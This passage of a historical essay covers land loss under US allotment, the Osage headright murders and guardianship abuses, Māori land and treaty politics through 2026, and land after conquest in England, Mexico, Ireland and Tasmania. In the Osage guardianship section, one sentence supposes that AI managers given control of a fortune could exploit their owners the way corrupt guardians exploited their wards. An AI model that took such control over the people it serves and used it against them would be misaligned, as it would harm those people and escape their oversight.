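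Inheritance is part of the reason. When an allottee died without a will, the heirs received undivided shares in the whole plot. If he had four children, and each of his children and grandchildren also had four, the plot would have 64 owners in the third generation after him, and $1,600 a year in rent would give each of them $25. A farmer who wanted to use the land would have to deal with all of them, and a bank would not lend against a plot that it couldn't seize.

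A higher land value does not necessarily benefit the family that received the plot. Many of the fee-simple plots on reservations belong to non-Native buyers or their heirs. The Native Land Information System's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* cites a 2017 farm census of 75 reservations, where Native Americans received about 13 percent of farm revenue. Dippel and colleagues also found that tribes used the land they still owned collectively more than families used trust plots, although they do not claim to have shown that the type of ownership caused the difference. Older estimates by Anderson and Lueck, reported in Anderson (2016), put the farm value per acre of tribal land well below that of individual trust land, so economists have not settled how collective ownership compares with individual trust ownership.

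### The Osage

The Osage began with much stronger defences than most tribes. In 1870 they sold their reservation in Kansas for $1.25 an acre. The sale put nearly $9 million in the Treasury at 5 percent interest, and they used part of the money to buy a new reservation of about 1.47 million acres from the Cherokee. Webb-Storey (1998), in *Culture Clash*, a dissertation on three Osage families, reports that the sale made the Osage the wealthiest tribe in the country.

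The Osage also held out the longest against allotment. By 1906 Congress was preparing to make Oklahoma a state and wanted land there for white settlers. This gave Osage leaders unusual bargaining power, according to HeinOnline, a legal database. Under the act they negotiated, members divided all the land among themselves, about 657 acres each, which left almost no surplus to sell. The tribe kept the oil, gas and other minerals under the whole reservation, no matter who later owned the surface.

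Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, a right to an equal share of the income from the minerals. Holders could not sell their headrights, but heirs could inherit them even if they were not Osage. The oil boom made headrights very valuable. Webb-Storey puts the yearly income from each in 1921–1925 at between $8,600 and $13,400. At the higher figure, a family with five headrights received $67,000 a year, and all the headrights together paid about $30 million.

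Many Osage could not spend this money as they liked. A 1912 act put the estates of minors and "incompetent" Osage under Oklahoma's county courts, which appointed guardians, usually local white lawyers and businessmen. In practice, officials presumed that Osage of at least half Indian ancestry were incompetent until they proved otherwise. Children got guardians even if their parents were alive, according to Osage Culture, a website on the tribe's history. From 1921 a restricted adult could receive no more than $1,000 a quarter, though a headright was soon paying over three times that.

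A guardian was supposed to work for the ward, but he usually had to satisfy only the judge who had appointed him, and some judges gave guardianships to political supporters. According to *Reign of Terror*, a teaching text by the Osage Nation's government, some guardians kept allowances so low that their wards had to borrow from them, then took property worth far more than the debt. The federal government charged about two dozen guardians with corruption in 1924, and all of them settled. The Osage knew what was happening and had money to hire lawyers, but a ward needed a court's permission to do almost anything about it. Any owner who handed control of a fortune to AI managers might have the same weakness.

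Because headrights could not be sold, inheritance was the main way to acquire one, so marriage followed by an early death became profitable. Mollie Burkhart was an Osage woman married to Ernest Burkhart, a white man. Her sister Anna Brown was shot dead in 1921, and her mother died soon after, apparently of poison. In 1923 a bomb killed another sister, Rita Smith, and Rita's husband. Each death moved headrights towards Mollie, who was falling ill herself and whose heir was Ernest. Ernest's uncle, the cattleman William Hale, had organised the killings. After the Osage asked for federal help, agents of the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, solved the case. Ernest pleaded guilty in 1926, and a jury convicted Hale in 1929 of having Mollie's cousin Henry Roan killed.

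Most suspicious deaths never reached a court. The Osage Nation reports estimates ranging from 25 victims to hundreds. Nobody can narrow that range much now, because local officials falsified death certificates. Officials attributed the death of Sybil Bolton, aged twenty-one, first to kidney disease and then to suicide. Her grandson, the writer Dennis McAuliffe, later investigated it as a murder.

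In February 1925 Congress barred people without Indian ancestry from inheriting headrights from Osage of half or more Indian ancestry, and barred anyone convicted of killing a person from inheriting from the victim. The ancestry rule exempted spouses in existing marriages and did not cover headrights left by Osage of less than half Indian ancestry. Non-Osage people went on inheriting headrights until 1978, when Congress limited them to income for their lifetime. Webb-Storey counted 559 headrights, a quarter of the total, held by non-Osage Native Americans or non-Indians in 1996.

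Headrights that left Osage ownership are hard to recover. Herrera, a journalist who has reported on efforts to return them, says the law treats a headright as property, which makes it difficult to take without compensation. That rule did little for the Osage in the 1920s, but it now protects people and institutions who hold headrights because of what happened then, although many acquired them innocently. Some owners want to give them back. Public Radio Tulsa (2023) reported that the Oklahoma Historical Society wanted to return a headright that had paid it more than $1 million since 1984, adjusted for inflation. The society needed Congress to make the transfer easier, and a bill was still being written.

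Oil money did last for some owners. Villarreal (2025), in *Black Gold*, studied the Creek Freedmen, people once enslaved by members of the Creek Nation, and their descendants. Each received 160 acres, almost always before anyone found oil nearby, so whether a plot held oil was nearly random. Villarreal linked allotment maps and drilling records to later censuses and compared owners who struck oil with owners who didn't. Children with oil on their land stayed in school longer, moved into white-collar jobs, and were more likely to own their homes by 1940.

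Congress had lifted most restrictions on the Freedmen's land by 1908, and they could largely use their oil money as they wished. The same freedom alone may not have been enough to protect the Osage, because Freedmen also lost land to fraud once the restrictions had gone. White guardians also controlled some of their children's fortunes, including that of Sarah Rector, who was eleven when drillers struck oil on her plot in 1913. Villarreal measured the average effect of oil wealth on Freedmen families, but not how much guardians took from them.

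### Late remedies

American courts eventually compensated some of the victims' descendants. The largest judgment concerned the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty had reserved for the Sioux under the same three-quarters rule that the Kiowa relied on. After prospectors rushed there for gold, Congress threatened to cut off the Sioux's food rations unless they gave up the hills. About a tenth of the men signed, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special act in 1920, and they lost their first case in 1942.

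In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the Black Hills in 1877, plus 5 percent simple interest for the 103 years since, for a total of about $105 million. The Court declined to presume, as it had in *Lone Wolf*, that Congress had acted in good faith. It held that Congress could exchange tribal land for money as a trustee if it tried in good faith to pay full value, and otherwise owed compensation for a taking. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills back and accepting it would end their claim. With interest, the fund has since passed $1 billion.

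The Black Hills award depended on the treaty, because the Court had held in *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955) that the government owed no constitutional compensation for land that Native people occupied unless Congress had recognised their title.

Individual allottees had to wait almost as long. The government leased their trust land for grazing, timber and oil, collected the rent, and kept such poor records that it couldn't show what it owed to whom. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued in 1996. The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, with about $1.5 billion for account holders and $1.9 billion to buy fractional shares of land and return them to tribes. Payments began in December 2012, more than a year after Cobell died. People whose only claim was for a missing accounting received $1,000 each. The Osage, who had also sued over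 the management of their mineral money, settled for $380 million in 2011.

*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) restored legal authority to a tribe without returning land or paying money. Like *Worcester*, it began with a state prisoner, a Seminole man who argued that Oklahoma had no power to try him for a crime on the Creek reservation. Oklahoma answered that allotment had ended the reservation long ago. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that Congress had never ended it, so only the federal government or a tribe could prosecute him. Oklahoma courts soon applied the ruling to the Cherokee and other neighbouring reservations. People who owned homes and offices on Creek land in Tulsa kept them.

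Courts have since narrowed *McGirt*. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed states to prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. In July 2025 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to extend *McGirt* to taxation, and held that Alicia Stroble, a Creek citizen who lived on the reservation and worked for the tribe, owed state income tax. A federal appeals court had already held in 2010 that the 1906 act ended the Osage reservation. But the mineral estate survived, and in 2023 a federal judge ordered a wind-power company to remove 84 turbines because it had dug and crushed Osage rock for their foundations without a lease. The company appealed.

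*Lone Wolf* remains good law on Congress's power to break a treaty. The Supreme Court still describes Congress's authority over tribes as plenary, meaning complete within its field, but it said in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) that this authority is not absolute.

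## Māori land after the Treaty of Waitangi

When Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in 1840, Māori outnumbered settlers in New Zealand by about forty to one. By 1860 the two populations were roughly equal, and by 1896 only about one New Zealander in twenty was Māori. The treaty's terms did not change over this period, but they protected Māori land far less in 1896 than in 1840.

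### The two texts

William Hobson, a naval captain sent by London to become governor, presented the treaty at Waitangi, in the far north, on 6 February 1840. More than 500 chiefs eventually signed it. Its English and Māori texts did not match, and only 39 chiefs signed the English one, according to *The content of the Treaty of Waitangi*, by the national museum Te Papa.

In the English text, the chiefs gave the Queen sovereignty and kept possession of their land. In the Māori text, they gave her *kāwanatanga*, or government, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*. *Māori- and English-language versions*, in the national encyclopedia Te Ara, translates the second term as the exercise of chieftainship. A chief who knew only the Māori text could reasonably expect his people to keep deciding for themselves whether to part with land. Te Ara adds that the discussions before the signings may have mattered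 more than either text.

The treaty also gave the Crown pre-emption, the exclusive right to buy Māori land. Chief Justice Marshall had recognised the same monopoly in the United States. In *Te tango whenua*, the legal historian Boast thinks the British included it mainly because it was standard colonial practice, and partly to protect Māori from private speculators. Pre-emption also let the government buy cheaply and resell to settlers at a profit.

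In *National Overview*, a report for the Waitangi Tribunal, the historian Ward (1997) argues that Britain acted on bad information. Officials in London believed that settlers had already overwhelmed Māori and bought much of their land. They expected to rescue a weak people and to find plenty of spare land for colonists. Within months, the more thoughtful officials in New Zealand realised that Māori were much stronger than London had supposed and had little intention of giving way.

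### When settlers were the minority

In 1843 armed settlers tried to arrest two Ngāti Toa chiefs who had stopped a survey of land that the settlers' company claimed to have bought at Wairau, in the South Island. Twenty-two settlers died in the fight. Governor FitzRoy, who had few soldiers, decided that the settlers had been in the wrong and punished nobody. A government commissioner later rejected the company's claim to the land. The towns also needed Māori help. When the northern chief Hōne Heke fought the British in 1845, Auckland relied on neighbouring tribes to stay neutral or take its side. Māori farmers dominated the colony's agriculture until about 1860.

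This strength did more to prevent seizures than to secure good prices. By 1865 the Crown had bought about two-thirds of the country through signed deeds. In 1848 it paid the Ngāi Tahu people £2,000 for about 13 million acres of the South Island. The deeds usually promised reserves where the sellers could live, but Boast notes that many reserves were tiny or inaccessible. He also doubts that Māori in districts with little experience of selling land understood what a sale meant to the buyer.

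By the 1850s many tribes in the North Island wanted to stop selling. In 1858 several of them chose a Māori king and placed land under his protection, a movement known as the Kīngitanga. The government tried to get around this resistance by buying from whichever faction was willing. At Waitara in Taranaki it accepted an offer from a minor chief over the objections of a senior one, and in 1860 it sent troops to enforce the purchase.

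### War and confiscation

In July 1863 Governor George Grey ordered Māori living between Auckland and the Waikato, the heartland of the Kīngitanga, to swear allegiance and hand over their weapons. Those who refused would forfeit the land that the treaty guaranteed them. He then invaded the Waikato. According to The Spinoff's *Remembering raupatu* (2021), Grey and his ministers had planned the confiscations before the invasion, and by August they were recruiting soldiers by promising them a share of the land.

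The New Zealand Settlements Act, passed in December 1863, let the governor take land in any district where he judged that a considerable number of a tribe's members had rebelled. People who had stayed loyal could in theory claim compensation, but the government took land even from tribes that had fought on its side. Te Atiawa, a Taranaki tribe, says in its account of the 1865 confiscations that the government took whole districts whose residents had committed no substantial act of rebellion.

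The government confiscated more than 3.4 million acres, roughly an eighth of the North Island. It later returned much of this, though not always to the original owners. The Waikato tribes lost almost all their land. In Parliament, James FitzGerald called the confiscation measure an "enormous crime" and contrary to the treaty. But two years later, as Native Minister, he carried out some of the largest confiscations, according to The Meeting Place's *Raupatu and Remembrance* (2019).

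It is doubtful that the confiscations were profitable. Donald McLean, the minister in charge of Māori affairs in 1869, concluded that they had been an expensive mistake. But the colonists who wanted the land did not bear the full cost, because Britain supplied most of the regular soldiers and paid much of the expense. Ward thinks the British government might have restrained the colonists, and notes that it suggested recognising the Kīngitanga in some form. Instead, by 1865 it had handed control of policy towards Māori to the settlers' own ministers. In Fiji, which Britain governed directly from the 1870s, the British government rejected most settler claims and returned most of the land to Fijians, partly in reaction to events in New Zealand.

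A comparison of two neighbouring districts suggests that Māori kept their land longer where it was harder for the government to use force. By Ward's figures, Māori held 91 percent of the Waikato and 95 percent of the King Country, to its south, in 1860. After the war, the king and his followers withdrew into the King Country, and the government did not try to enter it for nearly twenty years. In 1890 Māori held 81 percent of the King Country and 17 percent of the Waikato. The King Country is also hillier and was harder to reach, so settlers wanted it less. But after its chiefs agreed to let in surveyors and a railway in the 1880s, the Māori share fell to 47 percent by 1910 and 13 percent by 1939.

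### The Native Land Court

By 1890, Māori had lost more than twice as much land through purchases under Native Land Court titles as through the confiscations. Parliament set up the court under acts of 1862 and 1865 and ended the Crown's monopoly on buying Māori land, so that Māori could sell to anyone once the court had decided who owned a block.

Under Māori custom, individuals and families had rights to use particular places and resources, but only the wider kin group could part with the land. The Native Land Court heard competing claims to a block and issued a certificate naming its owners, who could exchange it for the same kind of Crown grant that settlers held. At first the court named no more than ten owners per block. They may have been meant as trustees for everyone else, but the law treated them as outright owners who could sell. According to the NZ Herald, the court awarded a block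 at Ōrākei in Auckland to thirteen tribal trustees in 1869, and after they died the Crown treated them as individual owners and divided the land among their heirs.

In 1873 Parliament required the court to list every owner, which stopped ten people from selling everyone's land but made each person's share saleable. In a hypothetical example, a hundred people own equal shares in 1,000 acres worth £1 an acre. Surveys alone could cost 20 to 25 percent of a block's value, so the owners sell 200 acres to pay the surveyor. A government agent then buys forty people's shares, one at a time, and asks the court to divide the block. The Crown gets 320 acres and the other sixty owners keep 480, even though most owners refused to sell their shares. The agent can then buy shares from the remaining sixty in the same way.

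Using the court was voluntary in principle, but any claimant could start a case and relatives who stayed away risked losing their rights, so nearly all the remaining land passed through it. Hearings could last for weeks in distant towns. Wī Pere, a chief from the Gisborne region, told a royal commission in 1891 that people who had travelled to one sitting owed as much for provisions as their land was worth. Storekeepers in Hawke's Bay gave chiefs generous credit, and a government official reported in 1867 that the chiefs were selling land "in every direction" to pay their debts.

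Many individual sellers consented, and some had good reasons to sell. Ward accepts that Māori society had its own tension between individuals and the group, but he finds that sales slowed or stopped whenever a tribe could decide collectively, and that governments then changed the rules. A 1909 law required a public meeting of owners before a sale, but in 1913 the government exempted itself. In 1921 an official told the Native Minister that "it was impossible to purchase by assembled owners meetings", so the government had to buy from individuals. Even if each seller was willing, the law had taken away the group's power to refuse, as allotment did in the United States.

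The percentages below combine Ward's figures for the twelve North Island districts. The populations come from the nearest census or estimate.

| Year | North Island land in Māori hands | Māori population | Settler population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Nearly all | 70,000–90,000 | 2,000 |
| 1860 | 80% | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 1890 | 40% | 42,000 | 627,000 |
| 1910 | 27% | 50,000 | 1.0 million |
| 1939 | 10% | 82,000 | 1.5 million |

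Māori held about 35 percent of New Zealand's land in 1860 and about 8 percent by 1920. Settlers sometimes justified buying the land by predicting that Māori would die out, but the purchases continued for decades after the Māori population began to recover. Land loss probably slowed the recovery. The demographers Pool and Kukutai report in *Taupori Māori* that child deaths rose markedly in each region after Māori there lost their land, and took decades to fall again.

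### "A simple nullity"

Māori who went to court got little help. In 1848 Ngāti Toa gave the Church of England land near Wellington for a school. The church never built the school, and Wiremu Parata, a member of parliament descended from the tribe, sued to get the land back. In *Wi Parata v. Bishop of Wellington* (1877), Chief Justice James Prendergast dismissed the case. He held that the treaty was "a simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty, because Māori had no government capable of making one. He also held that no court could question the Crown's dealings with Māori title, since the Crown must be "the sole arbiter of its own justice". The ruling denied Māori even the legal recognition that Marshall had given the Cherokee's treaties in a judgment that Georgia ignored.

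In 1901 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, held that judges could inquire into Māori title after all. The colony's judges objected publicly, and by then Māori had lost most of their land. In 1941 the Privy Council ruled that courts could enforce the treaty only where Parliament had written it into a statute. From then on, the treaty's legal force depended on the wording a parliamentary majority chose.

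### How redress came

In 1975 a Labour government created the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has breached the principles of the treaty. Most of its findings are only recommendations. At first it could consider only events after 1975, but in 1985 Parliament let it consider events since 1840. By 1997 it had received about 650 historical claims.

Māori were still a minority, but they were harder to ignore. The share of Māori living in towns rose from 26 percent in 1945 to 71 percent in 1971, according to Pool and Kukutai, so city people saw their protests. In 1975 Whina Cooper, then nearly eighty, led a march the length of the North Island to Parliament. Two years later Ngāti Whātua protesters occupied what remained of the land at Ōrākei for 506 days, until the police removed them. Māori could also vote, and four seats in Parliament had been reserved for them since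 1867. Labour held all four in 1975.

In 1986 the government prepared to transfer vast areas of Crown land to state-owned companies, under an act that forbade the Crown to breach the treaty's principles. The New Zealand Maori Council feared that the Crown would lose land it might need to settle claims, and in 1987 the Court of Appeal ruled in the Council's favour. The court held that the Crown must act in good faith and offer some redress for past breaches, although the treaty did not stop an elected government from following its policies. The ruling gave Māori leverage, because ministers had to agree safeguards with the Council before they could complete the transfers.

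Redress also cost the Crown little and threatened few other owners. After a tribunal report in 1992 alarmed farmers, Parliament barred the tribunal from recommending that the Crown take back private land. The Waikato tribes settled in 1995 and Ngāi Tahu in 1998, each for NZ$170 million in cash and Crown property, along with a formal apology. Ngāi Tahu's advisers had put its losses at NZ$12 billion to NZ$15 billion, so it received a little over 1 percent. All the settlements together come to between NZ$2.5 billion and NZ$3 billion. There is no agreed total for the losses, and any estimate depends heavily on how one values land that settlers later improved.

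Māori survived as a people with leaders, records and votes, unlike the Aboriginal nations of Tasmania, whom colonists had almost destroyed by the 1840s. Despite their votes, Parliament overrode Māori when other voters felt threatened. In 2003 the Court of Appeal finally rejected *Wi Parata* and allowed tribes to claim customary title to the foreshore and seabed. Within eighteen months Parliament vested most of this area in the Crown. The dispute led Māori politicians to found their own party, now called Te Pāti Māori.

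### The Treaty Principles Bill and after

After the 2023 election, the centre-right National Party formed a government with two smaller parties, ACT and New Zealand First. As Newsroom's *Which policies survived the negotiations* (2023) reported, ACT wanted a referendum on the treaty. National agreed to support a bill defining the treaty's principles, but only as far as the parliamentary committee stage. The bill would have recognised special rights for Māori only where a settlement had already granted them. ACT's leader, David Seymour, argued that everyone should have the same rights, and opponents replied that Parliament could not rewrite a treaty on its own. Around 42,000 people marched on Parliament, and about 90 percent of some 300,000 submissions opposed the bill. In April 2025 every party except ACT voted against it, and it failed by 112 votes to 11.

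New Zealand First had obtained a less conspicuous commitment to replace or repeal references to the treaty's principles in ordinary statutes, apart from those on settlements. Courts can enforce the treaty only through these clauses. In late 2025 Parliament made it harder to win customary title to the coast and removed school boards' duty to give effect to the treaty. In February 2026 the Cabinet agreed to repeal or weaken treaty clauses in about nineteen more laws. Officials had advised keeping seventeen clauses, amending nine and repealing three, according to Te Ao Māori News' *‘Lack of honour’* (2026). The tribunal said the education part of the plan might be worse than the Treaty Principles Bill, because nobody had expected that bill to pass.

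In July 2026 the tribunal recommended that the government halt the whole review (Te Ao Māori News, *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review*, 2026). Ministers refused, saying they had a mandate for change and wanted clearer, more consistent laws, but they ran out of time to pass those laws before the November election. ACT and New Zealand First campaigned to abolish the tribunal, although both would allow the historical claims lodged before September 2008 to be finished. New Zealand First has promised a referendum on the Māori seats, and ACT has raised the idea.

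The three governing parties won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Parliament normally has 120 seats, but it grows when a party wins more local contests than its national vote entitles it to. Te Pāti Māori, which had urged supporters to give their national vote to its allies, won five of the seven Māori seats and so added four seats to Parliament, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Māori voters halted Government’s trajectory, says Debbie Ngarewa-Packer* (2026). Without those four seats, the governing parties would have had a majority, with 65 of 126. At the end of November, the governing parties were seeking the support of the new Opportunity Party, which had campaigned on honouring the existing settlements and giving the treaty more weight in lawmaking.

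## Landowners under conquest in England, Mexico, Ireland and Tasmania

The Crown and private buyers acquired most Māori land through purchases, though Britain also fought a war for some of it. Conquerors who took a whole country by force had to decide what to do with its landowners. They could leave the owners in place and tax them, or give the land to their own followers. Much depended on whether the conqueror needed the old owners to govern, farm or pay tax, and whether his followers wanted the land.

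### England after 1066

William, Duke of Normandy, defeated King Harold of England at Hastings in October 1066. He claimed the throne as the lawful heir of Edward the Confessor, who had died that January, and he treated Englishmen who had fought him as rebels who had forfeited their land. At first he let many other English lords keep their estates if they submitted. But several of them rebelled over the next five years, and his followers expected a reward.

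In 1086 William's officials compiled Domesday Book, a survey of land in England south of the river Tees. It lists who held each estate just before the conquest and twenty years later, and roughly what the estate paid its lord each year. *Domesday Book and the transformation of English landed society, 1066–86* (Baxter and Lewis 2019) presents early results of a project to identify all these landholders. The work is slow because the survey lists about 29,000 properties under only about 1,800 personal names. In a draft of the article, Baxter and Lewis estimate that English landholders received about 8 percent of the income from land in 1086.

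| Landholders in 1086 | Number | Yearly income from land |
|---|---|---|
| English clergy holding directly from the king | 15 | £2,335 |
| English lay lords listed by name among the king's tenants | 44 | £1,515 |
| Minor royal servants with English names | 376 | £886 |
| Lay tenants of other lords, with English names | 1,177 | £1,498 |
| All English landholders | 1,612 | £6,234 |
| Everyone in the survey | 7,335 | £76,817 |

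The 8 percent figure overstates the English share. More than a third of that land was church land held by English bishops and abbots, who could not leave it to their families. The total also includes the land of the bishop of Exeter, a Norman cousin of William, because William's law counted as English anyone who had lived in England in Edward's time. Without the clergy, the English share was about 5 percent.

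William did not need English lords, because Normans could collect the same rents. He kept some Englishmen who were useful in smaller ways, including a cook, a huntsman and several reeves (estate managers). He doubled the king's income from his own land and assigned nine-tenths of the country's landed wealth to about 150 people.

Historians disagree about how orderly the redistribution of land was. Frank Stenton thought that William controlled it throughout, while Robin Fleming has argued that Norman lords took a great deal by theft and intimidation. The Normans still relied on English titles to land, and a lord often claimed a manor by showing that it had belonged to the Englishman whose estate the king had given him. The officials of 1086 therefore had good reason to record the owners of 1066, though they did not intend to return the land.

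The people who worked the land mostly stayed on it, but on worse terms. In 1066 the survey area had about 34,000 small landholders, mostly free peasants whose land brought in less than £1 a year, and by 1086 their number had fallen by roughly nine-tenths. Baxter and Lewis stress that the Normans had not killed most of them. Officials now counted them among the peasants of a lord's manor, presumably because they had lost status and income. The new lords created more manors and charged higher rents. Landholders' total income rose slightly, even though William's army had devastated the north and land in Yorkshire had lost two-thirds of its value.

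### Mexico after 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He could not have captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, without tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. After the city fell in 1521, a few thousand Spaniards had to rule millions of people whose languages they did not speak. Local nobles already knew who owed tribute and who could be sent to work. The Spanish confirmed many of them as hereditary lords, let them keep their land, and relied on them to collect tribute and supply workers.

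Moctezuma II, the emperor whom Cortés had taken prisoner, died in 1520. According to *Moctezuma's Children* (Chipman, 2005), the Spanish later acknowledged his three principal heirs as "natural kings" with certain inalienable rights. This also helped the Spanish legally, because Cortés maintained that Moctezuma had voluntarily submitted to the king of Spain, and that claim was more convincing if Moctezuma had been a lawful ruler with authority to hand over.

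Cortés gave Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the encomienda of Tacuba, a town near the capital. An encomienda gave its holder the right to collect tribute and labour from the people of a place, but not legal ownership of their land. TheCollector's *The Unbelievable Life of Isabel Moctezuma, the Last Aztec Princess* reports that Isabel's was one of the largest in the region, and that some scholars think Cortés made it large to discourage her from claiming more of what Spanish law entitled her to. TheCollector's *Where Are Montezuma’s Aztec Descendants Now?* reports that other members of the family governed the Indigenous population of Tenochtitlan under the Spanish viceroy.

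Moctezuma's heirs defended their property in Spanish courts. His granddaughter Leonor and her Spanish husband, Diego Arias de Sotelo, spent the rest of their lives in lawsuits, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Moctezuma’s Descendants in Aguascalientes*. In 1568 the authorities exiled Diego to Spain for his part in a plot against the Crown, but the couple's son took over the family's encomienda of Ecatepec. An English or Irish family might have lost all its property for a lesser offence. Moctezuma's descendants married Spaniards, some acquired Spanish titles, and some were still drawing pensions from the Mexican government in the 1930s.

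Tlaxcala kept its privileges as a community. In 1535 the Crown promised never to grant it to a private lord, and an Indigenous council went on governing the province. The council sent delegations to Spain to defend these rights, which were based on Tlaxcala's help in the Spanish conquest. Spanish farmers and ranchers still bought or occupied land in the province, and the council complained about their cattle.

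Over the next two centuries, Indigenous landowners elsewhere in central Mexico fared worse, largely because of disease. By the early seventeenth century epidemics had reduced the population by perhaps nine-tenths, although estimates of its original size vary widely. The Spanish had at first wanted tribute and labour more than land, but now there were far fewer people to pay tribute, much land lay empty, and the growing Spanish towns and silver mines needed wheat and meat. From 1591 the Crown let people who had occupied land without a proper title obtain one for a fee. Many Indigenous nobles also sold or leased land to pay their debts, and they lost influence as Spanish officials took over their work.

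By 1700 Spanish estates held much of the best land around Mexico City. In the valley of Oaxaca, farther from the main Spanish markets, Indigenous villages and nobles probably still held most of the farmland. The Crown had reason to protect them because villages paid tribute and their lawsuits kept powerful colonists in check.

### Ireland, 1641–1703

Before 1641, English governments confiscated land in Ireland mainly from Gaelic lords, as in the plantation of Ulster. The Catholic descendants of medieval English settlers, known as the Old English, mostly kept their estates. In October 1641 Catholics in Ulster rebelled, and many of the Old English soon joined them. From then on Parliament treated both groups as Irish papists, giving religion more weight than ancestry.

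Parliament had little money for a war in Ireland. Under the Adventurers' Act of 1642 it borrowed from investors, called adventurers because they ventured their money, and promised to repay them with 2.5 million acres that it would confiscate after winning. It pledged this land seven years before Oliver Cromwell arrived to conquer it. By the end of the war Parliament also owed its soldiers years of pay, and land was the obvious way to settle the debt.

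The English Parliament's *Act for the Settlement of Ireland* (1652) began by denying any intention "to extirpate that whole nation". It offered pardon to ploughmen, labourers and others "of the inferior sort" who submitted. Catholic landowners forfeited all or part of their estates unless they could prove that they had constantly supported Parliament, and those who kept a right to some land had to take it west of the river Shannon. The full title of *An Act for the speedy and effectual Satisfaction of the Adventurers* (1653) refers to encouraging Protestants "to plant and inhabit Ireland", but too few came. Most Irish labourers and tenants stayed where they were, although some officials wanted to send them west as well. The Protestant landowner Vincent Gookin objected in 1655 that the new owners could not farm without them.

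William Petty, surgeon-general of the English army, directed the Down Survey of 1656–58, which measured the land so that the government could divide it. Trinity College Dublin's *The Down Survey* calls it the first detailed land survey of a whole country anywhere. According to the Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland, the survey got its name because surveyors laid down a measuring chain. Clerks then drew up the Books of Survey and Distribution, listing the owners of 1641 on the left-hand pages and the new owners on the right. The Irish Times' *Books of Survey and Distribution, mid 17th century* describes a page where the abbreviation "Ir. Pa.", for Irish papist, was enough to justify taking an owner's land.

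Charles II became king in 1660 with the support of many Irish Catholics, who expected their estates back, but he also depended on the Protestants who now held them. Acts of 1662 and 1665 made adventurers and soldiers give up a third of their grants so that some of the former owners could recover land. Families with friends at court did best. The Butlers, relatives of the king's chief minister in Ireland, the Duke of Ormond, recovered much of their land in Tipperary, while their Gaelic neighbours the O'Dwyers recovered nothing.

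Estimates of how much Irish land Catholics still owned varied widely. *Land Owned By Catholics in Ireland in 1688* (Cambridge University Press, online 2016) compares Petty's figure of a little under a third of the good land with a contemporary's figure of about a fifth and a later historian's of an eighth or a seventh. A count through the Books of Survey and Distribution gives 22 percent of all land. Maps by Trinity College Dublin (2013), based on modern measurements, give a lower starting figure for 1641. The blog London Landscape Observatory (2013) reproduces the same project's later figure.

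| Year | Catholic share, from seventeenth-century land records | Catholic share, by modern measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1641 | 59% | 42% |
| 1670 | – | 17% |
| 1688 | 22% | – |
| 1703 | 14% | – |

The modern maps leave out the 12 percent of the country that the surveyors did not cover, which may explain part of the gap. But both series imply that after the Restoration Catholics held a little under two-fifths of their earlier share of the land.

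In 1685 the Catholic James II came to the throne, and Protestants began to fear that he would reverse the settlement. Petty estimated that between 1683 and 1687 rents fell from 3 shillings and 6 pence an acre to 2 shillings and 6 pence, and the price of land fell from fourteen years' rent to ten, so an acre that had sold for 49 shillings would have fetched 25. Petty owned a great deal of this land and was hardly neutral, but his figures are a rare attempt to measure landowners' fear of expropriation. In 1689 James's Irish parliament voted to return all the confiscated land to the heirs of those who had owned it in 1641. James had resisted because he knew how Protestants in England would react. His defeat by William III at the Boyne in 1690 kept the vote from taking effect.

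The Irish army fought on for fifteen months after the Boyne. William wanted his troops for his war against France, so in 1691 he offered terms at Galway and Limerick that let many Catholics keep their estates. The government largely honoured these terms, which protected 525,000 of the 1.09 million Irish acres of good land that Catholics still owned in 1703. Some landowners who had submitted straight after the Boyne, without an agreement, lost their land. William gave much of the confiscated land to his favourites, but the English Parliament took it back and sold it in 1702–03. The sales raised about £725,000, less than half what Parliament's commissioners had predicted, partly because buyers doubted that their titles would last.

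The penal laws, which restricted Catholics, reduced their share of the land further. Acts of 1704 and 1709 barred Catholics from buying land and required a Catholic's estate to be split among his sons, unless the eldest became a Protestant. The English traveller Arthur Young put the Catholic share at 5 percent in 1776. Most of this last decline happened because owners joined the established Protestant church and so kept their property, an option the Cherokee did not have.

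England needed Irish tenants and labourers, but it could replace the landlords with creditors and soldiers eager for their estates. The new owners then became an obstacle to returning the land. In 1736 Archbishop Boulter, who opposed restoring the estates of the Earl of Clancarty to his son, wrote that about two-thirds of Protestant estates had once belonged to Catholics. If one family recovered its land, the owners of the other estates would worry about losing theirs.

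### Tasmania

When Britain founded a colony in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803, probably between 3,000 and 15,000 Aboriginal people lived there. British officials made no treaty with them and bought no land from them. From the beginning, officials treated all of Australia as Crown land, on the theory that people who did not farm or fence the land and had no government that Europeans recognised did not own it. Later lawyers and historians called this terra nullius, land belonging to nobody, although officials at the time rarely used the phrase. Unlike Native Americans, whose right to occupy their land Marshall had recognised, Aboriginal people had no title that a colonial court would accept, so they could not even sell their land. When the Tasmanian settler John Batman claimed in 1835 to have bought land near what is now Melbourne from its Aboriginal owners, the governor of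 New South Wales declared the purchase void.

For about twenty years the colony was small and the two peoples often traded. In the 1820s thousands of free settlers arrived to raise sheep for wool, and the government gave them land. They wanted the open grasslands, which Aboriginal people had maintained by burning and used for hunting. The settlers did not need Aboriginal labour, because the British government supplied them with convicts.

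Settlers and Aboriginal people fought the Black War in Tasmania from the mid-1820s to about 1832. Settlers killed Aboriginal people in raids on their camps, often at night, and abducted women. Aboriginal bands attacked farms and shepherds' huts. Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828. In 1830 he sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line to drive the Aboriginal people onto a peninsula, but they captured only two people.

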